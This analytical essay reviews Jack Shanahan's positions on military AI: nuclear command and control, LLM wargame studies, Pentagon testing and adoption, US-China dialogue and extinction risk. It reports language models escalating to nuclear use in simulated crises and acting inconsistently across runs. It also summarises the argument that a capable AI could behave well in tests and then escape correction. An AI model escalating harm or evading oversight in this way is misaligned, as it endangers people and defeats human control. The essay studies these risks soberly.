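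AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because politicians have too much confidence in their own judgment and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none seeking AI to make nuclear decisions. The commentary argues that arms races, misperception and fast weapons that leave less time to think are greater dangers.

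This argument is convincing about launch authority, and Shanahan would agree with most of it. The claim that leaders would also not blindly follow AI advice is less convincing, because a president can reject every AI recommendation and still rely on a map or threat assessment that AI helped produce.

### Language models in simulated crises

In several recent experiments, LLMs have made nuclear decisions in simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

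Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95 per cent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times because a random accident built into the simulation escalated its already extreme choice. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit.

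Jensen and colleagues got a much lower figure by asking for single decisions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 to 23 per cent of choices, depending on the model.

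The two results are closer than they look. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the experimental design, since Payne's models played to win against opponents that also escalated. AI Frontiers repeats the popular summary that the models resorted to nuclear weapons "95% of the time", which confuses the share of games with the share of decisions.

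The models' inconsistency, which an analyst would miss by running each prompt only once, is the more useful finding for Shanahan's argument. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of Jensen and colleagues' escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models decide in a board game whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language. Launching guaranteed a win under the rules, and the prompt never mentioned civilians, so these rates are weak evidence of what the models would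 advise in a real crisis.

Stronger models have come out since these tests. Shanahan's argument depends on a model's advice being able to change an officer's mind, which none of the three studies measured. Still, the studies give good reason not to treat a single LLM answer as an expert's considered view.

### Shanahan's remedies

Shanahan wants people to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He wants military and intelligence leaders to begin studying in detail where AI could influence nuclear decisions, and to rank the possibilities from most likely to most dangerous. He wants red teams, which attack a system to find its faults, to test the results, and he wants people to be able to step in quickly when a system goes wrong. He would prohibit the use of AI where the combined effects looked bad enough. He also supports wargames, but warns that no existing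 simulation captures the whole nuclear system in a real crisis.

Disclosure is the easiest of these measures to implement and probably the first that will stop being useful. As more military software includes an LLM, almost everything will end up labeled as involving AI. Stating which reports depend on the same model would help more, because an officer could then judge whether two matching warnings are independent. The mapping studies would have to supply this information.

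The Federation of American Scientists suggests a useful addition it calls firebreaks, which would prevent a tool approved for maintenance or sorting images from moving into a more sensitive role without a new review and new tests. Without firebreaks, AI might reach nuclear decision-making through a series of small changes that nobody considered together.

A country could do all this on its own, which matters because compliance with a treaty would be very hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that even inspectors inside a building could not be sure what code its computers normally ran. In 2019, Shanahan disliked the term "arms control" for AI because he saw AI as largely a commercial technology. By 2025 he was calling for official and unofficial talks on AI and nuclear weapons, though he still thought a formal agreement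 was unlikely in the near term.

### Is AI already in NC3?

In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. This claim was too strong even then. The same article quotes Cotton, the commander responsible for American nuclear forces, telling the Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command intended to use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to humans.

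The Federation of American Scientists' account of its February 2026 roundtable treats AI as already present in parts of NC3. IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) states that integration into NC3 "is accelerating across multiple states". Shanahan sits on the executive committee with people from the Pentagon, Strategic Command and industry. The committee advises IST's project on AI and NC3, which has four working groups, on competition, global perspectives, technical development and norms, and planned to deliver its recommendations by late 2026.

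Neither organisation names a country's system or describes what the AI does in it. "Integration" could mean software that predicts when a radio will fail, or software that a general uses to judge whether missiles are on their way. The evidence is good enough to reject Shanahan's claim but too vague to show how much danger the integration has created. His proposed studies are also more urgent, because he expected direct integration over the next decade and it seems to have begun already.

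### What is left for humans

Near the end of the article, Shanahan lists qualities that he says machines cannot replicate, including deductive reasoning, common sense and moral judgment. Deductive reasoning no longer belongs on the list. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with versions for a computer proof checker.

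Skill at deduction is weak evidence that an AI would judge a nuclear crisis well, because nobody can check a claim about an enemy leader's intentions the way a proof checker confirms each step of a proof, least of all within half an hour.

Moral judgment is a less clear case. In Touchent's English runs where Claude Sonnet was already winning, the model launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. So a model can produce moral reasoning that goes along with restraint. But that restraint varied with the language the model was reasoning in, which makes it a poor basis for a launch decision.

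Shanahan's case for human responsibility is stronger if it doesn't depend on a list of things machines can't do, since that list gets shorter as models improve. Someone still has to answer for the decision, and Congress and voters can hold a president to account for a launch in ways they can't hold a model to account. A person can also refuse, as Petrov in effect did, for reasons nobody wrote into the system beforehand.

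The hardest objection is that a future AI might be better than people at avoiding nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* acknowledges that delegating the decision could make it more rational. If so, insisting on a human could lead to more deaths, and Shanahan himself says that humans will always be highly fallible. But a government could use an AI's better judgment by letting it advise against a launch, while still requiring a human to approve one.

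## Competition with China, the pace of adoption and catastrophic risk

Outside nuclear command, Shanahan usually complains that the Pentagon adopts AI too slowly. He made that case to a Senate forum in December 2023. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, Shanahan (2023) ranked AI with the agrarian and industrial revolutions and said that a country that adopted it quickly and widely might gain an advantage that was "perhaps even decisive". As evidence he cited Ukraine, where the side that adapted faster, partly by updating AI models already in the field, seemed to gain an edge.

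He said the Pentagon was badly placed to do this because its bureaucracy had developed around buying hardware. Small AI projects succeeded but failed to spread, and spending did not match what leaders said about AI's importance. He wanted "bigger AI bets", with much more money and AI built into weapons and decision-support programmes from the start, because Maven had shown the limits of adding it to old systems. He also wanted the services to reorganise around the technology. He warned that an organisation that avoided risk was heading for "irrelevance and even obsolescence".

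Shanahan firmly rejected the idea that the United States had already lost to China. In his experience, the Chinese military had the same trouble spreading AI through its ranks. This is thin evidence, because he had run American programmes, not Chinese ones. In the same testimony, he urged intelligence agencies to compare the two countries' progress continuously. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, one of the think tank's directors complained that the government still had no standing capacity to make such comparisons for new technologies.

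Shanahan also worried that the United States and China each believed, often because of exaggerated claims, that the other was fielding military AI quickly. Both might then rush out systems that were "untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe", in what he called a "race to the bottom". Yet he ended by saying that the United States "cannot afford to slow down".

### Speed and testing

To resolve this apparent contradiction, Shanahan would start with small early releases. A team gives users the simplest version that does something useful, then improves it with the developers and testers, as Maven did with its first crude algorithm. This exposes mistakes while little depends on the software. Leaders also need to know who has the authority to accept which risks. He also wants AI assurance, his term for testing, red teaming and responsible-AI rules applied throughout a system's life. He told the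 senators that there was "no inherent contradiction" between assurance and moving fast. Talks with China would reduce the suspicion that tempts both sides to skip tests.

Early release works well when mistakes do little harm. An analyst loses a few seconds to a wrong label on a drone video, but a wrong label in a weapon can kill someone before anyone can correct it. The method is therefore suitable only if early versions are kept out of lethal decisions, and the Pentagon has since become much less patient with that restriction.

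Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, on 9 January. It was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Parts of it are close to Shanahan's own views, including its call for constant experiments, commercial models and feedback from operators within days.

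However, it departs sharply from his advice on testing. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It also directs officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Shanahan told his Georgetown audience in 2019 that rigorous testing before fielding was what set the United States apart from Russia and China, Breaking Defense reported.

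Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts AI and ignores reliability. That slightly overstates the case. The strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact" and for standards for experiments, though none of the measures it names is an error rate.

A defender of the 30-day rule could argue that new models usually make fewer mistakes, so an untested new model may serve a soldier better than a well-tested old one. That will sometimes be true, but a model that is better on average can still be weak at one skill, as *HumanSightBench* found, and only a test for the particular mission would reveal that weakness.

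In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) examined whether the Pentagon could do the testing. They think many of the old barriers deserved to go. But in May the department went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, and they found no matching growth in its capacity to evaluate the models. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars without naming an office to do the work or directing money to it. The department then missed the July deadline for first demonstrations of the strategy's showcase projects and said nothing about their status.

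If each of the eight suppliers released a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 models a year, or about one every eleven days, and would have to check each one for many different uses. With a fixed number of testers, faster releases mean less testing per model.

Shanahan is right that speed and assurance are compatible, provided someone pays for the testers, which the Pentagon of 2026 has mostly not done. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has documented, and then work around it. Skipping the tests could therefore slow adoption.

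### The Track 2 talks with China

Shanahan joined a series of US-China Track 2 talks around 2020, soon after he retired. Track 2 talks are unofficial meetings between experts, often former officials who can brief their old colleagues afterward, while Track 1 talks are official meetings between governments. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the series, based on interviews with Shanahan and an anonymous former senior American official before a meeting in May 2024.

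When Shanahan arrived, the group was drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He recalls that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently and that the two sides were "talking past each other" until both put their definitions in writing. The Chinese also used "platform" for what the Americans called a "system". Definitions matter because a country that defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that none of its own qualify can promise never to use them without giving up any weapon it has.

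The former official said that the Chinese preferred to begin with broad principles, and that the Americans used exercises to show why principles were not enough. In one exercise, a fictional country's weapon kills a pilot from another country because the weapon's algorithm makes a mistake. The first country says it was an accident. If relations were tense, nobody would believe this, and the country could not prove it unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. The official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese".

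The group then worked on draft testing standards, which the Americans hoped to finalise in Thailand. One part covered investigations after an accident, such as a death or the loss of a tank or ship. Neither country would let the other's investigators in, so the standards were meant to give each side some reason to trust that the other would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

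In one discussion, a Chinese participant suggested that a 75 per cent safety level would be enough. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four chance of an accident, he asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

Critics complain mainly that such meetings give Chinese intelligence several days with Americans who used to run sensitive programmes, and that the resulting papers bind nobody. The former official more or less concedes the spying, assuming that somebody at every meeting is there to collect information, but welcomes it because an intelligence report is a quick way to get the American message to Beijing. That is a fair answer for intended messages, but it does not address the risk that the Americans will reveal something by accident.

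Shanahan said he "understands completely" why people are pessimistic, but that he goes into each meeting "with my eyes wide open" and that talking is better than fighting. This explains why he takes part but doesn't show that the talks change anything. R. David Edelman, who takes part in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, gives a better defence in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says that officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion on one subject, and that unofficial groups can try out ideas that governments remain free to disown.

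The evidence that the Track 2 talks had influence comes mainly from people involved in them. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 work, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. That is plausible, but the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. Ryan Hass of Brookings called it "shambolic" because the two governments arrived expecting to discuss different things.

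### Where official talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi have since revived the official talks. In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) added that the governments would speed up work on military crisis communications, but found no major breakthroughs.

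An incident channel would help in the case of the dead pilot, because the country at fault could explain itself within minutes. But for the explanation to be believable, each side needs some knowledge of how the other tests its weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to addressing this in November, when he said he hoped to exchange model-testing standards with China, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

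Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Bessent's account of what they agreed. The Chinese state news agency's account, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports Xi's statement that AI must remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work.

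Bessent gave two versions of the leaders' agreement. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that involve AI. In the other, neither country launches a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second is much weaker, because a general could order the operation and leave autonomous weapons to pick every target in it. Shanahan's group spent years working on this kind of ambiguity, which the agreement seems to leave unresolved.

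### From norms to arms control

In 2019, Shanahan preferred norms to "arms control" for AI, but in his 2025 article he named "arms control dialogues", AI dialogues and broader talks between states as possible settings for discussing AI and nuclear weapons.

This mostly reflects a change of subject. He had objected earlier because AI has commercial uses, and it is hard to see how a treaty could limit software that hospitals and banks also need. Nuclear weapons have no commercial market, and governments have negotiated limits on them for decades. His position on conventional weapons seems unchanged, since the code of conduct his Track 2 group worked on was voluntary.

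Shanahan also changed his mind somewhat. By 2025 he was arguing that without agreements or established norms, countries would become more likely to put AI directly into nuclear command. He had also seen how weak a norm can be. According to a note to the article, the State Department's draft declaration on military AI included a request that governments keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear use. The published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons.

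### Whether there is a race to win

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Democrats also make this argument. Chuck Schumer, who hosted the forum where Shanahan testified, has said that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

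Arbel and Tokson reply in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that this race has no finish line, because nothing short of conquest would let the United States stop China from catching up. AI knowledge also spreads quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Competitors knew where to look simply because they knew the approach worked. Rivals also train their own models on the leader's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges that Chinese companies had obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

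Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last. The makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades because their factories and skills are hard to copy. The best argument for racing is that an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to prevent this. If they are wrong, being first matters a great deal, and so does the danger that the winner builds a system nobody can control.

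Shanahan also doubts the "AI arms race" narrative, which he and Frazier challenged in a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode (Frazier and Shanahan, 2025). One reason may be that, as he described in his Senate testimony, believing in a race can make both sides behave recklessly. Arbel and Tokson make nearly the same argument, but they conclude that the United States can safely take a measured pace at the frontier. Shanahan thinks that fast adopters may gain a decisive advantage and that slowing down is too dangerous.

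A weakness in his position is that Chinese planners cannot see the Pentagon's tests, so they would take the bigger bets he recommends as proof that the Americans were racing, however careful the testing was. The draft testing standards matter so much to his argument because they are the only part of his programme that could show a rival that the Americans were moving fast without being reckless.

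### Extinction and the case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop the contest altogether. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow modern AI through training rather than designing its inner workings, so they cannot choose what it will want. They compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who reproduced, yet those humans invented contraception. They say a machine much cleverer than people and with slightly wrong goals would use the resources that people need to live, even if it hated no one, and nobody could stop it. They propose a worldwide ban on building such systems, with monitoring of large collections of AI chips and a willingness to destroy data centres that break the rules.

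In a comment on the book that Marcus reprinted, Shanahan wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", but allowed that this might be "a failure of imagination on my part". He did not explain his doubt in the comment. He also thought the proposals for global guardrails "deserve serious consideration", though he did not say which ones.

Shanahan's main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about learning from mistakes. His approach to adoption is to release something small, see how it fails and fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this stops working once a system is clever enough to behave well in tests and too powerful to correct afterwards, because there would be no chance to fix it after the first serious failure. Shanahan accepts the same reasoning about nuclear command, where he wrote that there may be "no better case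 for applying the precautionary principle", but he does not put frontier AI as a whole in that category.

Taking a halt seriously conflicts less with "cannot afford to slow down" than it seems to. A ban on training more powerful models would still let the Pentagon adopt existing ones, and if China stopped too, much of Shanahan's reason for hurrying would disappear. Verification would be the hard part, because two countries that won't let each other investigate a single weapons accident would have to allow checks on their most valuable computers. Large data centres are at least harder to hide than the code inside a weapon.
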